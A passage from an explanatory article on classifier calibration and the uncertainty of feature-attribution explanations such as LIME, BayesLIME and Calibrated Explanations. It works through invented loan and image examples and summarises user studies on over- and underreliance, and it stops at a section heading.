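# Calibration and overconfidence in explanations of classifier predictions

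## What a confidence score and an explanation each tell the user

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It may sort photographs of moles into benign and malignant, or loan applications into those that will end in repayment and those that will end in default. Developers usually build one by training a model on many labelled examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. For a new input, the classifier produces a predicted class and, in most cases, a confidence score between 0 and 1.

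Most image and text classifiers are neural networks, whose last layer produces one raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. The resulting numbers are positive and add up to 1, and the largest is the confidence score. With two classes and logits of 3 and 0, the score is 0.95. This calculation does not guarantee that predictions with a score of 0.95 are right 95% of the time, even though the score looks like a probability.

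Unlike a confidence score, an explanation concerns what led the model to the predicted class. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, sort explanation methods by the form of their output. Feature attributions give each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. LIME, a well-known method, computes them by fitting a simple model around a single case. For images, a heat map colours the regions with the largest attributions. Other methods present a similar example, such as a typical member of the predicted class, or a counterfactual, which is a small change to the input that would have produced a different class. Text explanations give the reasons in sentences. An explanation display is everything an interface shows a user about one prediction, from the label and score to the heat map, feature list or text.

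An explanation can be accurate even when the prediction is wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reproduce a photograph that an image network wrongly labelled "stone wall" with a score of 87.63%. A heat map for that prediction would still highlight some part of the picture, and might accurately show which part the network had used, but it would not help the user decide whether to believe the label.

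### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence scores agree with how often it is right. Of all its predictions with a score of 0.8, 80% should be correct, and likewise for every other score. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as a condition on probabilities:

P(predicted class = true class | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

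No finite set of test cases can settle whether the condition holds, because scores vary continuously and few predictions share exactly the same one. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore groups predictions into bins by score. For each bin it takes the gap between the average score and the share of right predictions, and it then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

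ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

In this formula, nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, accₘ is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and confₘ is the bin's average confidence score.

Suppose a classifier gives 100 predictions a score of 0.9 and gets 70 of them right, and gives another 100 a score of 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gap between score and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10. The average score of 0.75 exceeds the overall accuracy of 0.65 by the same 0.10, so all of the error is overconfidence.

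ECE alone would not show whether the scores were too high or too low. If 80 of the predictions at 0.6 had been right, the second bin would also have a gap of 0.20, but because its scores were too low. The ECE would rise to 0.20, even though the average score and the overall accuracy would both be 0.75. Binning also hides some error, because overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out within a bin. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ECE tends to understate miscalibration for reasons of this kind.

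A confidence score with a perfect ECE can still be unhelpful. If 80% of a bank's borrowers repay, a program that prints "will repay, 0.8" for every applicant is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the bank choose between them. A useful score must also be higher for right predictions than for wrong ones.

### Why neural networks tend to be overconfident

Guo and colleagues recount that research in 2005 had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In their own tests twelve years later, an old five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%.

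Guo and colleagues base their explanation on the negative log likelihood, the loss that training reduces. For each example, this is minus the logarithm of the score the network gives to the right class, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and a score of 0.99 gives 0.010. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the scores towards 1. This is harmless on the training examples, but the network still makes mistakes on new ones, now with very high scores. Guo and colleagues observed this during one training run, when the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% but the likelihood on the same images got worse. The network had become more accurate while its probabilities became less realistic. Deeper and wider networks had higher expected calibration error (ECE), as did those with weaker regularisation (the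 penalties that discourage extreme internal values), although Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

They also found that temperature scaling reduces overconfidence with little computation. It divides all the logits by one number, T, which developers choose using examples held back from training. With T = 2, logits of 3 and 0 become 1.5 and 0, and the score drops from 0.95 to 0.82. Accuracy does not change because the classes stay in the same order. For the 110-layer network, the ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26%.

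Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared several generations of image networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs in a thousand classes, and found that the newer ones tended towards underconfidence. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for an older design. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. But this correction depends on new inputs resembling the ones used to choose T. When the researchers corrupted the images heavily, with blur or simulated fog for example, recalibration left some networks worse calibrated than they were without it. The ImageNet pattern also did not carry over to four sets of medical images, where the ranking of designs changed. Overconfidence still occurs in newly trained specialist models. *MUSE* (2026) describes a classifier for millimetre-wave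 radio signals that was overconfident on all four of its datasets until temperature scaling cut its ECE by 45 to 70%.

A user can also ask a language model to write down how confident it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put questions to 11 models, which gave an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The models were underconfident on easy questions, but on the hardest version of a task about predicting a person's age at death, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance of success was 9.6%.

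Those 11 models are no longer recent, and the best newer models are better calibrated on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models in its June 2026 group were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, while the leading models in July were nearly calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 0.1 points. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), three Claude models had median ECEs between 0.066 and 0.075 on text classification, while the 16 other language models were all above 0.157.

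Overconfidence persists in frontier models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories at answering questions, and 120 of their 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. When GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, gave a confidence of 90 or above, its stated confidence averaged about 98, but only about 82% of those answers were right. This figure is only loosely comparable with the model's portrait result, which averages over all answers rather than just the most confident ones. Still, good calibration at one task is evidently poor evidence of good calibration at another.

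### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A calibrated score of 0.6 for loan repayment can describe two different situations. In one, the bank has data on thousands of applicants with the same income, debts and history, and 60% of them repaid. In the other, the applicant is a beekeeper, the training data contain only two beekeepers, and 0.6 is little better than a guess. The uncertainty in the first case is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or overlap in the data and would remain with more training data. In the second case it is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge about such applicants and could shrink with more data.

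Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two examples. Someone about to toss a coin cannot know whether it will land heads or tails, but a person who speaks no Swahili and is just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail can look it up. They also borrow an example in which a weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% based on hardly any data.

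Whether uncertainty is reducible or irreducible depends on the set-up. If the bank adds a question about savings to its form, applicants who used to look identical may separate into good and bad risks, which removes uncertainty that seemed irreducible. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) holds that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more examples or more features.

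Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that some epistemic uncertainty never shrinks with more data of the same kind. In Young's construction, all the training examples come from one region of inputs, while a hidden coin flip fixes the label in another region. No number of examples from the first region reduces the uncertainty about the second, but a single example from the second removes it. A bank that has only lent to salaried employees is in a similar position when a self-employed person applies. Young also shows that a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement among several separately trained networks, can fall to zero while the real uncertainty doesn't change. An "epistemic" figure displayed beside a confidence score may therefore need checking as much as the score does.

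The distinction affects what users should do next. When the model lacks knowledge, it makes sense for the system to withhold its prediction and pass the case to a person who may know more. *Explainability through uncertainty* (2024) treats an uncertainty estimate as a form of explanation and sends uncertain cases to a human expert. Other schemes replace the single score with several numbers, such as neutrosophic triples, which give separate degrees of truth, indeterminacy and falsity.

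### Doubt about the explanation itself

A feature list or heat map has weaknesses of its own, over and above those of the prediction. Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, a literature review led from Karlsruhe and Regensburg, examined 92 papers and divided the sources of uncertainty into four:

- **Data:** records may be wrong, missing or out of date, as when a faulty sensor feeds a clinical monitor.
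- **Model:** the chosen type of model may not suit the problem, or the case may lie where training examples are sparse.
- **Explanation method:** many methods rely on random sampling and adjustable settings, so two runs on the same patient can rank the same features differently.
- **Human:** users differ in expertise, in attitude to risk and in how sure they are of their own judgement.

Förster and colleagues found that researchers have mostly studied these sources separately, although one can contribute to the next. An attribution may faithfully reproduce a model's internal logic in a region where the model is unreliable, and it will then misdescribe the world. They also note that most widely used methods output single numbers with no range around them. A bar of length 0.25 looks the same whether a second run would give 0.24 or 0.05. They regard this as a source of unwarranted confidence,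 but add that there is little evidence so far on how showing or hiding uncertainty changes what users do.

Miscalibration can thus arise in the model's score, in how certain the explanation appears, and in the user's trust. Each can fail without the others. In an invented loan decision, all three are sound at first. A bank's classifier predicts that an applicant will default, with a score of 0.70. The display lists irregular income as the main reason, with an attribution of 0.25 and a range from 0.22 to 0.28. Among past applicants with the same score, 70% defaulted. Repeated runs of the explanation method stay within the displayed range. The loan officer expects such predictions to be right about seven times in ten and reads the applicant's bank statements before deciding.

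The score can be wrong even when the attribution and its range are as good as before. Suppose the display shows 0.95, but only 70% of past applicants with that score defaulted. The officer has kept a tally of earlier cases and so treats a score of 0.95 as about a 70% chance of default. A new colleague without the tally would not know to make this correction.

Next, suppose that the score is again a calibrated 0.70 and the officer trusts the prediction to the right degree, but the display shows the attribution for unstable income as 0.25 with no measure of uncertainty. A second run would have given 0.05 and ranked the short credit history first. The officer may still make a sensible decision about the loan. But when the applicant asks why the bank refused, the applicant is advised to steady an income that may have had little to do with the refusal.

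Even when the score and the explanation are both sound, the officer can trust a prediction too much or too little, and recalibrating the model would not fix this. After ten correct predictions in a row, the officer stops opening the bank statements and treats a score of 0.70 as a certainty. An officer who has just seen the model fail badly might instead ignore a prediction that deserves some weight.

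### Reliance, and why more trust is not always better

Research on such users separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to use it. Overreliance means accepting a wrong prediction, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces both ideas to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation.

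A user who agrees with a prediction may have reached the same view alone, so agreement by itself doesn't show reliance. In one common study design, the user decides first, then sees the prediction, then decides again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes what this design can detect. If the user was right and the prediction wrong, switching counts as overreliance and keeping the first decision counts as correct self-reliance. If the user was wrong and the prediction right, switching counts as correct reliance and keeping the first decision counts as underreliance. If the first decision matches the prediction, the design can't show whether the user relied on the prediction.

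Underreliance on AI is sometimes more common than overreliance, although overreliance gets most of the attention. In the quiz games of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their chances to take correct help from an AI model, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they started out right.

Greater trust in a classifier can make decisions worse. Suppose a classifier predicts repayment or default for 100 loan applicants and is right about 80. An officer accepts 72 of the right predictions and 8 of the wrong ones. Since there are only two classes, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer, so the officer is right in 72 + 12 = 84 cases, better than the classifier alone. The bank then adds a persuasive explanation to each prediction, and the officer accepts 78 of the right predictions and 18 of the wrong ones. Acceptance rises from 80% to 96%, underreliance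 falls, and a questionnaire would probably record higher trust, but the officer is now right in only 78 + 2 = 80 cases.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which explanations from language models made users rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. It also cites research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, a biased model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. The drop in accuracy alone does not show how much of the harm came from the explanations and how much from the biased predictions. Afroogh and colleagues also argue that the field should largely give up explaining opaque models to end users,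 and they choose their evidence to support that view. Still, the findings are enough to show that higher trust alone is not an adequate measure of success.

A better aim is trust calibration, meaning that a user's trust matches the actual reliability of the system or of the single prediction. The idea comes from research on industrial automation, where operators had to judge when to rely on their equipment. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept it for well-defined problems but object to its spread into medicine, law and finance. To call someone's trust too high or too low, a researcher must know which predictions were correct, and in many real decisions nobody can find out. A bank, for example, eventually learns whether the people it lent to have repaid, but never whether the applicants it turned away would have done so, and so it cannot tell from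 its own records whether its officers were right to trust the predictions behind those refusals.

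## LIME and the missing error bars on feature attributions

When nobody can check whether a prediction was right, a user may have only its explanation to judge it by. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed LIME for such judgements in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The method is model-agnostic because it uses only the scores a classifier gives to submitted inputs, not the classifier's internal numbers. For a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare these reasons with medical knowledge, but like most feature attributions, they come without error bars.

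### From altered copies to a bar chart

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then works in five steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts missing. In an image, it greys out the missing patches.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score for the class in question.
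3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
4. It selects a handful of parts, often ten or fewer, and fits a linear model to the scores. In a linear model, each part adds or subtracts a fixed amount, its coefficient.
5. It displays the coefficients as a bar chart, or highlights the image patches that have positive ones.

The weight of a copy is π = exp(−D²/w²), where D is its distance from the original and w sets the size of the neighbourhood. With w = 0.5, a copy at distance 0.25 has a weight of 0.78, and a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.02. The fit then chooses the coefficients that make this sum over all copies as small as possible:

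Σ π × (classifier's score − linear model's score)²

In an invented film review, only the words "gripping" and "long" affect the classifier's score for "positive". The score is 0.80 for the full review, 0.35 without "gripping", 0.90 without "long" and 0.45 without either. A linear model matches all four scores if it starts from 0.45, adds 0.45 for "gripping" and subtracts 0.10 for "long". A chart of these weights would have a long bar for "gripping" in favour of "positive" and a short bar for "long" against it.

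### Simulated users, huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on simulated users. They trained several kinds of classifier to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, then labeled a random 25% of the features untrustworthy to represent leaked data and other clues that a sensible person would discount. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user, a short program, received only LIME's explanation, a linear model with ten features. It deleted the untrustworthy features from this model and distrusted the prediction if the model's output changed. Across 100 runs, LIME led to more accurate judgments than three alternative methods, for every classifier and on both sets of reviews.

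In this test, a prediction is trustworthy if it does not depend on bad features, even if it is wrong. For example, a classifier might mislabel a sarcastic review based on words that are reasonable features, and the test would count trust in that label as correct.

In the paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing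 the patches LIME highlighted in the same photographs.

The number of students who trusted the model fell from 10 of 27 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. No control group looked at the pictures twice without the explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Even so, this is a clear case of an explanation lowering undeserved trust in a model. It worked because anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf.

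Another LIME experiment compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The first was right on 94.0% of test posts and the second on 88.6%, but on web pages about religion the first was right on 57.3% and the second on 69.0%. The first had learned to rely on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. Lay people who saw explanations were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages.

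Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, got a less encouraging result with product reviews. Their weaker classifier had too little training, so it had no obvious giveaway like "Posting". They compared nine ways of highlighting evidence, including LIME, and none helped lay people spot the weaker classifier significantly better than random highlighting did.

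### What the bars leave out

A bar chart of LIME's weights looks the same whether the linear model fits the classifier well or badly. Suppose a review contains the words "not good". The classifier's score for "positive" is 0.10 with both words, 0.90 with "good" alone, 0.30 with "not" alone and 0.50 with neither. If all four versions of the review have equal weight, the best linear model starts from 0.65, adds 0.10 for "good" and subtracts 0.50 for "not". It misses every score by 0.15. It also gives "good" a positive weight, although in this review the word lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.10. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear model may fail where the classifier is strongly non-linear, and suggested estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user.

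LIME's attributions also depend on which perturbed copies of the input it happens to draw. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. For the same person and classifier, LIME's attributions with 100 copies contradicted its attributions with 2,000.

LIME's attributions do not show whether the prediction is right. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, an image network labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", with a score of only 0.32. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both instruments have. The researchers commented that such an explanation increases trust even when the top class is wrong, because the network is not behaving unreasonably. That may be true of the network as a whole, but a user deciding about this one picture would do better to look at the score. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop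 Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) makes the related point that heat maps for a right class and a wrong class can look alike.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni measured how convincing the evidence for wrong predictions can be. They took texts that a neural network had classified with a score above 0.9, half of them correctly. Participants saw only the three strongest pieces of evidence and guessed the class. A guess that matched the network's prediction scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if unsure, and one that did not match scored −1 or −0.5. LIME's evidence averaged 0.74 for right predictions and 0.64 for wrong ones on product reviews, and 0.75 and 0.64 on abstracts of scientific papers. Words picked at random scored 0.10 or less.

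Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni treat this as a strength because convincing evidence for a wrong class can help a developer find a model's weakness. But it also makes persuasive evidence a poor guide for someone deciding whether to accept the prediction. Participants who could read the whole review might have noticed more of the errors.

The researchers also tested uncertain predictions, those with scores below 0.7. Participants saw the predicted class, the probabilities and the evidence on both sides, then guessed the true class. With LIME's evidence on product reviews, they averaged 0.50 when the network was right and −0.45 when it was wrong, compared with 0.53 and −0.43 with random words. People seem mostly to have followed the network, and LIME's evidence helped them notice the network's mistakes no more than random words did.

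### Credible intervals in BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack and colleagues attach a range to each attribution by treating LIME's linear fit as a problem in Bayesian statistics. Their method, BayesLIME, models the classifier's score y for an altered copy as

y = φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + ε

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing, φᵢ is the attribution of part i, and ε is the error of the linear model. The error has variance σ²/π, which is smaller for copies close to the original because their weight π is larger.

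Before seeing any scores, the method assumes that the attributions follow a normal distribution around zero. The scores turn this into a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of φ is in the light of the copies drawn. For a given σ², the posterior is again normal:

φ ~ Normal(φ̂, σ²V), with V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹

Z is the table of zeros and ones for all the copies, Π holds their weights, and I is the identity matrix, which comes from the initial assumption. The centre, φ̂, equals LIME's coefficients if both methods use the same weights. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior, so under the model's assumptions the attribution has a 95% chance of lying inside it.

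An approximation shows what makes the interval narrow. If each part is present in about half of the copies, the variance of an attribution is roughly

4s² / (π̄N)

where s² is the weighted average squared error of the linear fit, π̄ is the average weight and N is the number of copies. The interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. With s² = 0.05 and π̄ = 0.5, that is about ±0.08 for 250 copies, ±0.04 for 1,000 and ±0.02 for 4,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many copies, or a fit with a quarter of the squared error.

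BayesSHAP does the same for SHAP, the other widely used attribution method. SHAP builds on Shapley values, a game theory rule that divides a payoff among players according to what each one adds. The attributions and a base value sum to the classifier's score. KernelSHAP, a common version, fits the same kind of linear model as LIME but weights the copies by a formula from game theory. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 0.125.

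In the COMPAS example, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 copies, the intervals were narrow enough to rank "female" first. Slack and colleagues also use the variance formula to estimate how many more copies an explanation needs, a number that LIME users have to guess. On average, their explanations were 53% more stable than those of LIME and SHAP.

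However, more copies do not correct a bad fit. In the "not good" review, 4,000 copies would give "good" an interval from about 0.09 to 0.11, although the word lowers the score. Slack and colleagues prove that, as the number of copies grows, the uncertainty about the attributions falls to zero while the error term converges to the bias of the linear model. They calculate a separate distribution for that error, and a display would need to include that distribution too.

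The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the choice of neighbourhood. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, point out that equally plausible neighbourhoods can produce different explanations of the same case. They studied if-then rules, such as "if income is below this amount, predict default". Each rule can be accurate around its own case and still contradict the rule for a nearby case where the two overlap. Adding a condition to rules that were too general reduced their measure of contradiction by an average of 10.58%, so most of the contradiction remained.

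### A narrow interval around a wrong prediction

A narrow interval around an attribution is little evidence that the classifier's prediction is right. In an invented version of the husky example, a classifier labels a husky in snow "wolf", with a score of 0.94. When LIME greys out the snow, the score drops to about 0.34, and greying out anything else makes almost no difference. The attribution for snow is therefore 0.60. The linear model fits well, with s² = 0.0025, and the average weight is 0.5. With 1,000 copies, the 95% interval is 0.60 ± 0.01.

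The user sees a high "wolf" score, one dominant reason and a tiny error bar, but the animal is a husky. BayesLIME is still working correctly, because its interval describes how much the snow contributes to the score, and the snow does contribute about 0.60. BayesLIME calculates this interval from the altered copies, their weights and the classifier's scores for them. It does not use the true label, so a wolf in the same snow could produce the same display.

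Conversely, a classifier may be right about an animal because of a complicated combination of ears, muzzle and coat, which a linear model fits badly. The intervals would then be wide, and a user who mistook them for doubt about the prediction might reject a correct answer. Whether to believe the 0.94 depends on the classifier's calibration, which no number of altered copies can establish. Slack and colleagues' user study, with 31 people, included only images that the classifier had got right, so it did not test how narrow intervals affect trust in wrong predictions.

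### Showing or suppressing uncertain inputs

An imprecise sensor reading makes an attribution uncertain even if the explanation method is perfect. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) compared two ways of handling this. One recalculates the attribution for many plausible readings and prints a margin of error beside it. The other adds a penalty to LIME's fit that shrinks the attributions of uncertain inputs and moves some of their influence to other features. In one example, the penalty cut alcohol's attribution from +2.5 to +1.3 and raised sulphur dioxide's from 0.9 to 1.4.

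The researchers asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to act as wine inspectors. A program predicted each wine's quality from 0 to 100 using five chemical readings, two of them uncertain, and participants accepted wines they judged to be above 50. Each person judged 15 wines with one of five displays and 15 with another. The displays showed no explanation, plain bars, bars with margins, suppressed bars, or suppressed bars with margins. The analysis covered 131 people.

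Showing the margins slowed participants down and did not improve their decisions. They took 18.3 seconds per wine with margins and 15.3 with plain bars. They got 12.0 of 15 right with margins and 12.6 with plain bars, a difference that was not significant. With suppressed bars, they got about 13.9 right and reported more trust in the system and more confidence in their decisions.

The apparent advantage of suppression comes from a study in which every prediction was on the correct side of 50. Anyone who copied the program would have got all 15 wines right, so anything that raised trust could only help. Wang and colleagues chose this set-up deliberately and left wrong predictions to later work. They also warn that some users may take a suppressed bar to mean that an input hardly affects the prediction when it does. The display would then look more certain because it described the model less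 accurately.

Their interviews with 12 other people suggest why margins may not help. One interviewee believed a low vinegar reading should count in a wine's favour, but the program gave the reading −0.1, with a margin of 1.0. He or she took the margin as permission to add a point to the wine's score. Others read the margins pessimistically and lowered their estimates.

### Heat maps from a hundred networks

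Training could have produced a slightly different network whose predictions were equally good but had different explanations. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) studied this in *A Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explanations in Power Quality Disturbance Classification*, using a classifier of disturbances in electrical power, such as sags (drops in voltage), swells (rises) and flicker. In one example, three versions of the network correctly labelled a signal "flicker and sag", but one relied mainly on the sag, another on the flicker, and the third on both.

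The researchers use a Laplace approximation to generate such versions without retraining. It places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained network's parameters, narrower where a small change would sharply increase the training loss. They draw 100 versions of the network from this distribution. For each one, they blank out one short stretch of the signal at a time and record how far the score falls, which gives a heat map along the time axis. The 5th percentile of the 100 maps keeps only the regions that are important in nearly all versions.

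Chen and colleagues used synthetic test signals, so they knew exactly where each disturbance was. On all 3,000 signals, the 5th-percentile map put 65.6% of its relevance inside the disturbance, compared with 64.1% for the ordinary map. But the overlap between the most relevant moments and the disturbance fell from 0.677 to 0.643. Both changes were statistically significant. On a set of 150 signals, which the researchers used for comparison with LIME and SHAP, the share of relevance inside the disturbance rose by 2.2 percentage points, but this gain was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

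The averages don't show how much the results vary by fault type. The share of relevance in the right place rose from 44% to 63% for swells but fell from 36% to 32% for sags. Eight of the 15 fault types last for the whole signal, so almost any map scores close to 100% on them. An engineer would need to know the fault type to choose a suitable percentile, but the classifier is meant to determine that type.

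Disagreement between the 100 heat maps was a poor indicator that an input differed from the training data, and the uncertainty of the prediction was a much better one. Chen and colleagues tested both on 104 stretches of real recordings, which differed from the synthetic training data. They measured how often a real recording got a higher uncertainty value than a synthetic one, where 0.5 is chance. The spread of the heat maps scored 0.54. The entropy of the class probabilities scored 0.94 with the same 100 versions of the network and 0.99 with the original network alone. The uncertainty of the prediction also took much less computation. A full set of 100 maps took 27.7 seconds per signal, against 0.125 seconds for an ordinary map, although a method that varied only the last layer took about 0.11 seconds.

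### Explanation size as a sign of error

One property of an explanation does carry information about whether the prediction is right. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses formal explanations, which come with a mathematical guarantee. For an image, such an explanation is a set of pixels. As long as those pixels stay the same, the predicted class provably will not change, even if every other pixel changes by up to a set amount, such as 5%. The program starts with all the pixels and discards those that a verification tool proves unnecessary, until it can discard no more.

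For a small network that classified handwritten digits, the explanations averaged 177 of 784 pixels when the prediction was right and 399 when it was wrong. A plausible reason is that small changes could easily switch many of the wrong predictions to another digit, so the explanation has to keep more pixels fixed. An explanation's size therefore reflects how fragile the prediction is, whereas a credible interval in BayesLIME reflects how precisely the perturbed copies determine a coefficient.

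Wu and colleagues used explanation size and the confidence score together to classify 300 unseen digit predictions as right or wrong. They classified 82% of them correctly, and 73% of a similar set of traffic sign predictions. Half of the predictions in their samples were wrong, so guessing would have given about 50%. Errors are rarer in ordinary use, where the digit network is right 93.76% of the time and makes about 62 errors in 1,000 predictions. If the method were 82% accurate on right and wrong predictions alike, it would catch 51 of those errors and also flag 169 correct predictions.

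The threshold would also have to change with the kind of input. On images manipulated to fool a network, even correct predictions needed explanations of 466 pixels on average, more than wrong predictions needed on ordinary images. A small explanation also does not rule out a shortcut, because a classifier that relies heavily on snow could call a husky a wolf based on a few bright patches. The method is also slow for now, taking about 28 seconds per explanation for the small digit network and about four minutes for a traffic-sign network that was still tiny by current standards.

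## Calibrated Explanations: probability intervals inside the explanation

BayesLIME takes a classifier's scores as given and measures how precisely the altered copies determine each attribution. If the scores are overconfident, the error carries over to the attributions, because they reflect differences between scores. Suppose a bank's classifier gives an applicant with an irregular income and a long history as a customer a score of 0.90 for default. The score would be 0.70 with a regular income and 0.99 without the long history. Subtracting each of these from 0.90 gives irregular income a weight of +0.20 and the long history a weight of −0.09.

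In the bank's records, however, 70% of past applicants with a score of 0.90 defaulted, compared with 62% of those with 0.70 and 85% of those with 0.99. Weights calculated from these frequencies are +0.08 for the income and −0.15 for the history. Overconfidence has changed the size of both bars and put income first, when history should be first.

The original weights still describe the classifier accurately, and a developer looking for faults may prefer them, but a loan officer needs probabilities that match what applicants do. Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023) argue in *Calibrated Explanations* that if a model misrepresents reality, a faithful explanation of it is more likely to do harm than good. They assume this and do not test it. Their method, also called Calibrated Explanations, first calibrates the classifier and then explains the calibrated probabilities.

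### Two probabilities from Venn-Abers prediction

Developers first set aside some of the labelled data as a calibration set and train the classifier on the rest. Any classifier that outputs scores can be used. The 2023 method handles two classes, and *Calibrated Explanations for Multi-class* (Löfström, Löfström and Johansson, 2024) extends it to more.

Vladimir Vovk and Ivan Petej introduced Venn-Abers prediction in 2012. It builds on isotonic regression, which turns scores into probabilities with a step function that never decreases. Isotonic regression sorts the calibration cases by score. Wherever the share of positive cases would fall as the scores rise, it merges neighbouring cases into a block and gives every score in the block the block's share of positives as its probability.

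Venn-Abers prediction runs this procedure twice for each new case because the true label is unknown. It first adds the case to the calibration set as a negative, which gives the lower probability, and then as a positive, which gives the upper probability.

Suppose a new applicant's score falls in a block of nine past applicants, seven of whom defaulted, and the block's boundaries stay the same in both runs. If the new applicant counts as repaying, 7 of 10 have defaulted, so the lower probability is 0.70. If the applicant counts as defaulting, 8 of 10 have defaulted, so the upper probability is 0.80. A block of 99 past applicants with 77 defaults would give probabilities of 0.77 and 0.78. The interval is narrower when the calibration set contains more cases with similar scores.

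A display often needs a single number as well. The method merges the two bounds with a formula that Vovk and Petej derived from the log loss:

p = upper / (1 − lower + upper) = 0.80 / (1 − 0.70 + 0.80) = 0.727

The result is a little closer to 0.5 than the interval's midpoint of 0.75, because the formula divides the midpoint's distance from 0.5 by one plus the interval's width. An interval from 0.50 to 1.00 has the same midpoint but gives a merged probability of 0.667. Sparse calibration data tend to widen the interval, which moves the merged probability closer to 0.5.

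The interval still matters because predictions with the same merged probability can rest on very different amounts of data. *Ensured* (Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary, 2024) gives the example of an 85% probability that is itself highly uncertain. A user who saw only the 85% might trust it too much. The paper extends the method to search for feature changes that would narrow the interval.

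Venn-Abers prediction groups cases by score, regardless of their features, so a narrow interval does not mean that the training data included many similar people. A beekeeper with a score of 0.90 may be grouped with hundreds of salaried applicants and get a narrow interval, even if the training data contained only two beekeepers.

### Changing one feature at a time

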